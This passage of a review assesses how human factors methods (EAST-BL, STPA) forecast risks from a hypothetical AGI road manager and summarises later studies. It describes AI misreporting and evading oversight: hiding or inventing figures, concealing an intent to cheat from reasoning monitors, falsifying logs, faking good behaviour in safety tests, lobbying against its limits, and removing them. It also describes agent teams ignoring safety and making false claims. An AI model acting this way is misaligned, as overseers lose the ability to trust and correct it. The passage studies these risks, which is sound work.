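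### What the researchers disagree about

The team members differ in their confidence in these controls. In 2023 Read, Baber, Hancock and seven other human factors researchers published separate answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which ideas from their discipline matter most, and how the discipline can help. Each had an unenforced guideline of 500 words for all three answers. They wrote independently and afterwards allowed only minor changes, such as fixing typos, so their disagreements remain visible.

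Read's two greatest fears are existential. An AGI asked to solve the climate crisis, armed conflict or hunger might decide that humans are the cause (probably correctly, in Read's opinion) and remove most or all of them. Or it might look after people so well that they no longer need to work or solve difficult problems, which would enfeeble the whole species. Read accepts that such care would be good for the many people who now live or work in poor conditions, but asks whether humanity would lose its chances to learn, its sense of purpose and its control over its own future.

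Read also doubts that people could monitor a mature, superintelligent AGI through screens and controls made by human designers, because the AGI would probably design the interface itself. This creates a difficulty for the road study, which Read co-authored. The AGI would decide what its controllers see of its plans, so their access to its "mind" would be only as reliable as the AGI itself.

Read's alternative begins with joint optimisation, a principle from sociotechnical theory that calls for designing technology and the social arrangements around it together. For AGI, this would mean changing regulation and government as the technology changes, instead of applying old procedures to a transformed world. Read would also develop controls with the people who have to apply them, including AI developers and policymakers. Read thinks human factors methods can identify what could go wrong, but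 that specialists are likely to produce worse remedies if they write them alone. The main obstacles are time and human factors specialists' limited influence over AI companies and regulators.

Baber's objection is aimed at the controls inside the AGI. He argues that alignment, the attempt to make an AGI's values match human ones, cannot solve the problem, because it rests on a mistaken idea of how people express values. In decision theory, an agent's values become utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is. Two agents are aligned if their actions contribute to the same utility. Baber considers the obvious ways of achieving this and rejects them:

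- Designers could write down the utilities themselves. Baber expects this to become an arms race, with people and the AGI each devising new utility functions to counter the other's.
- The AGI could watch people and infer what they are trying to achieve, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. But this still assumes that human values are clear and consistent enough to turn into numbers.
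- Designers could use fixed duties instead of utilities. Taken to an extreme, this produces a rigid set of rules.

He would rather have an AGI consider the consequences of its actions case by case, and learn through discussion and negotiation how people experience them. He thinks this approach would make it implausible for an AGI to turn the whole world into paper clips because its goal was to make them, as in Bostrom's famous thought experiment.

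Baber's criticism applies well to the invented scoring rule for the aircraft, because the rule assigns a numerical value to a civilian's life. A fixed limit requires less of the designers, who only have to agree on what the aircraft must never do, without comparing every possible outcome. Baber also leaves open the hardest part of his own proposal, which is how to tell whether an AGI that discusses consequences fluently is moved by them.

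Hancock doubts that any limits will hold. He describes an "autonomy paradox", in which companies promote AGI as a way to give people more freedom, while people's freedom shrinks as the machines' freedom grows. He expects an AGI to try to remove the limits people impose, and most likely to succeed, perhaps within attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second). An AGI might act before people could respond, but not that quickly, since one cycle of a fast computer processor lasts roughly 200 million attoseconds. Hancock also doesn't explain how the AGI would succeed, which would presumably depend on what it could reach and who could switch it off.

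He also argues, more practically, that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps their profits and drop it as soon as they think it threatens those profits. Professional design standards could constrain companies, but they take so long to write that they probably won't keep up with AGI. This matters for the wider-system controls, because many of them would be standards, codes of practice or regulation.

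## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

The forecasts are useful as lists of things that might go wrong but much less reliable as predictions. Published tests of the broken-links method found only weak to moderate consistency and accuracy, and nobody outside the team has tested the MILTON results. Later experiments on real AI systems produced some failures that resemble the forecasts and others that the method would probably miss.

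### Limits the authors admit

McLean and colleagues list several weaknesses in the road study. Nobody outside the research team checked the networks or the risks. The analysis doesn't cover what could happen if MILTON had internet access. It also leaves out links between agents other than MILTON, so the authors describe the 363 risks as only a subset of the risks.

Read and colleagues defend the lack of outside checks by pointing out that team members developed EAST and EAST-BL and have long experience of road safety research. They add that nobody seems to be building an AGI road manager, and "hence there are no available experts". This is true of MILTON as a whole, but outsiders could have checked most of its parts. Police officers and insurers, for instance, know what they do with crash data. Read, McLean and others had ten outside experts check their diagram of Australian road regulation,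 so the team knew how to run such a review. Experts might also have spotted omissions. The 33 agents include AGI controllers and maintainers, for example, but no company that developed MILTON.

Read and colleagues left out the internet because they were studying what happens when information fails to arrive, not how it travels. They recommend separate research on cybersecurity. But personal apps and social media are two of the three key agents in their network, and MILTON would seem to need the internet to use either. An attacker could also send false information instead of cutting a link. For instance, a false report of a crash might lead MILTON to clear a road that the attacker wanted empty.

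### What a broken link leaves out

Analysts using EAST-BL consider what happens when information is missing, but not when it is false, which can be much more dangerous. At the railway crossing in the earlier example, a missing "barriers closed" message only delays the train, and that delay is the only one of the two outcomes in the broken-links table. If the keeper sends the message while the barriers are open, the signaller lets the train through and it may hit a car.

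The same gap affects the loss-of-control risks. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might hide figures that reflect badly on it. Its controllers could notice that those figures were missing, but they would see nothing wrong if it sent them invented figures showing fewer deaths.

The team derived the 363 risks without using broken nodes, which can reveal the harm a system does by pursuing a bad goal even when every message gets through.

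The entries also lack the probabilities and severities that a measure of danger needs:

expected harm = sum of (probability × severity) over all the risks

Suppose the telephone between the signaller and the keeper fails for one train in 100, and one failure in 1,000 leads to a collision. That makes one collision per 100,000 trains. An analyst then describes the call in more detail, splitting "train approaching" into three items: the train's line, direction and arrival time. The table grows from four rows to six, but the telephone failure and collision rates stay the same.

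The count can rise as a system becomes safer. If engineers add a track detector that sounds an alarm at the crossing, they create a new link, which adds a row to the original table. So the figure of 363 doesn't measure how dangerous MILTON would be, and a lower figure after a redesign wouldn't show that the redesign had worked.

### Tests of EAST-BL

A risk assessment method should give similar results when the same person uses it twice (reliability), and the results should be right (validity). In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested both for EAST-BL, STPA and a related method, Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods twice. The researchers compared the two attempts to measure reliability and used a reference analysis to measure validity.

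All three methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Stanton, who helped to invent EAST-BL, and Salmon co-wrote the study, which makes this unflattering result more credible. Hulme and colleagues still see merit in using the methods if researchers extend them to make them more reliable and accurate.

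McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) made a second comparison in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts assessed the same hypothetical work system, each using a different method: EAST-BL, STPA, Net-HARMS or FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method). The researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA performed best overall, with the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient.

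This coefficient combines hits, misses and false alarms into one score, from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. The formula is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

where *TP* is the number of real risks the analyst found, *FN* the number missed, *FP* the number of false alarms and *TN* the number of harmless items correctly left out. Suppose a benchmark contains 20 real risks and 80 harmless items. An analyst who finds 12 of the risks and adds 8 false alarms has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The coefficient is (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) ÷ 1,600, or 0.5.

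With only one analyst per method, it's impossible to tell whether STPA is the best method or had the best analyst. People's results vary a lot, and combining them seems to help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared participants' Net-HARMS results with an expert analysis and found that individuals did poorly, but that accuracy improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. The MILTON team had one analyst write a list and several people review it. This should catch mistakes, but people reviewing a colleague's list are less likely to think of something different than people writing their own.

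These tests also provide little evidence about forecasts for AGI, because a benchmark made by experts can contain only the risks they thought of. If an analyst found a real danger that the experts had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm. This matters more for AGI, which nobody has ever operated, than for lifting boxes, where experts have seen most of what can go wrong. The problem extends beyond EAST-BL. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, for which Salmon is the corresponding author, acknowledges that the field lacks evidence of reliability and validity and has too few methods that can predict behaviour.

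### McLean's criticism

In statements that ten human factors researchers published in 2023, McLean also criticised the discipline's methods, writing that most are detailed but static and often slow to apply. An AGI could learn and change faster than analysts could redraw their networks. He also doubted whether hierarchical methods such as STAMP would suit future systems, which may be organised more like networks, and whether methods for assessing human teams would work for teams that include machines.

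He wants the discipline to make its methods more dynamic, or to combine them with computer simulation. One option is agent-based modelling, in which programmers give each simulated driver or vehicle its own rules and watch how thousands of them interact. If a broken-links entry records that drivers miss a warning about a closed road, a simulation could show the resulting queue growing until it blocks a hospital entrance, and could repeat the failure at different times of day. But somebody has to write the AGI's rules, and repeated runs won't correct them if they are wrong.

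### Is AGI the right thing to study?

Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University, another of the ten researchers, rejected the idea that AGI is possible. She argued that AI and humans are intelligent in different ways, and that AI cannot replicate a human, just as a human cannot replicate a dog's sense of smell. She would rather develop narrow AI for work that is dull, dirty or dangerous.

The MILTON and aircraft studies define AGI by what it can do, so an AGI wouldn't have to replicate a human. By that definition, progress since 2023 has made Cooke's position harder to defend. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had each of five Anthropic models build medical software and a news recommender, and write consulting proposals. One model can now do several very different jobs, though the study doesn't show that it does them all as well as people.

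Many of the road study's risks would remain even if Cooke were right. She suggests using AI to monitor and coordinate large systems of people and narrow AI, which is much of MILTON's job. Such a coordinator would still need to pass crash data to the government, and the data might not arrive.

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was far more concerned that people thought AGI had already arrived or could arrive within a few years. She described Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because the car seemed to drive itself, and she expected that somebody would eventually die after following ChatGPT's medical advice.

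Expecting AGI within a few years is now much more reasonable than Cummings allowed. Her warning about overtrust has held up better, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right. Controllers who trusted MILTON too much might not read its plans, and EAST-BL would record no failure because the plans had still arrived.

### The 2050 assumption

The estimates behind MILTON's 2050 launch date come from work published in 2011 and 2016. In the 2023 statements, members of the MILTON team disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Carden wrote that estimates of the time remaining were still getting shorter, while McLean thought AGI was a long way off. Stanton noted that predictions ranged from 50–100 years to never.

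Even if AGI arrives earlier, the 2050 date could still be right, since a state government might take many years to hand its roads to an AGI. But if the government did so in 2035, there would probably be fewer autonomous vehicles and roadside sensors than the team assumed. MILTON would have less direct control and would rely more on apps and media to influence human drivers. The team would have to redraw its networks, and governments would have 15 fewer years to prepare.

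### Later evidence from real systems

Several of the road study's loss-of-control risks begin when MILTON's plans or reasons don't reach its controllers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar problem in a real model, which they describe in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained the model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but hid its intention, so its reasoning gave readers a less accurate picture of its behaviour.

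This supports the general worry about overseers who can't see what an AI is doing. However, the problem in OpenAI's experiment came from how the researchers had trained the model, not from a broken data link. The overseers still received the model's reasoning, but it left out the intention to cheat. A second data connection would have carried the same incomplete text.

Two other studies examine groups of AI agents, so they are relevant to the links between agents that the MILTON team left out. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost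 to $1,000 or less.

No software could meet both the safety target and the savings target, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100, or $1,445.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers chose less safety than agents working alone. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about five points or less for two weaker models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so greater capability did not consistently widen the gap.

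Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part of the job. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification.

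The study strengthens the case for examining links between agents other than MILTON. It also exposes a weakness in EAST-BL. The method encourages analysts to look for ways to restore lost information, but some of these agents had the information and did nothing because the problem was outside their assigned task.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to a direct test of a broken link. The researchers compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in a team shared resources, such as a calendar or a budget, and were tested with and without a channel for talking to each other. Without the channel, the teams collapsed completely in two of the environments, which is the kind of failure EAST-BL is designed to find.

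Even with the channel restored, teams did worse than the single agent in every environment. In the personal assistant environment, the single agent fulfilled a particular user request about twice as often. Paliskara and colleagues observed agents stalling as teams grew, overriding each other's actions and making false claims. A future road system could have similar trouble if freight companies, insurers and car owners each had their own agents competing for road space. The results suggest that one central manager might coordinate traffic better, but they don't show that people could control it.

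The experiments do not validate the road study. They did not involve roads or anything like MILTON, and the comparison with the study's forecasts came afterwards. The study also lists 363 risks, so some will probably resemble whatever goes wrong later.

### What STPA can find

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the December 2025 study, starts from control instead of missing information. It models one simple loop in which a human controller sends commands to a system containing an AI, and sensors report back on what the system is doing. Analysts using STPA first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out why each might happen.

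A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The invented example below applies them to a command that suspends MILTON's control of a motorway during a flood. In every row, the cause can take effect even if all the messages arrive.

| Type of problem | What happens | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | MILTON keeps sending cars towards the water | The controllers wrongly believe that MILTON has allowed for the flood |
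| Given when not needed | Traffic jams form on a dry road | The controllers mistake an unfamiliar plan for a fault |
| Given at the wrong time | Cars have already entered the water | MILTON acts faster than the controllers can follow |
| Lasts for the wrong time | MILTON regains control before the road is clear | Businesses that depend on MILTON press for an early restart |

The first cause is an error in the controller's understanding of the system, which STPA calls the process model. In the 2025 study's examples, the controller might misunderstand the AI's goals, underestimate or overestimate its abilities (Cummings's worry), or trust safety tests in which the AI only pretended to behave well. The AI might also send manipulated feedback, or reject a genuine command by claiming that the controller is an impostor. STPA can find hazards even when every component works as its designers intended.

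Some of the causes are decisions made by the people in charge. A company might know it should switch an AI off but refuse because it depends on the system for revenue. A government might relax its rules after several years without an accident, even if the country had only been lucky. EAST-BL would be unlikely to identify either problem, because in both cases everyone has the information they need.

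The study is much narrower than the road study in other ways. It covers only systems already in operation and leaves out interactions between several AI agents, higher levels of management and regulation, and AIs that improve themselves. Its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to scan chats for bomb threats, a far simpler system than MILTON, which has 33 agents. The researchers don't claim STPA finds every hazard, and they leave open whether their framework would work for AGI.

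A control diagram also depends on the assumption that the upper levels can keep control of the lower ones. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book on STAMP, warns that a capable AI could act on any of the levels meant to oversee it. For example, it could falsify the logs its operators read or lobby the politicians who write its rules. McLean and colleagues imagine MILTON lobbying against human drivers, and that lobbying could also weaken the laws that limit MILTON.
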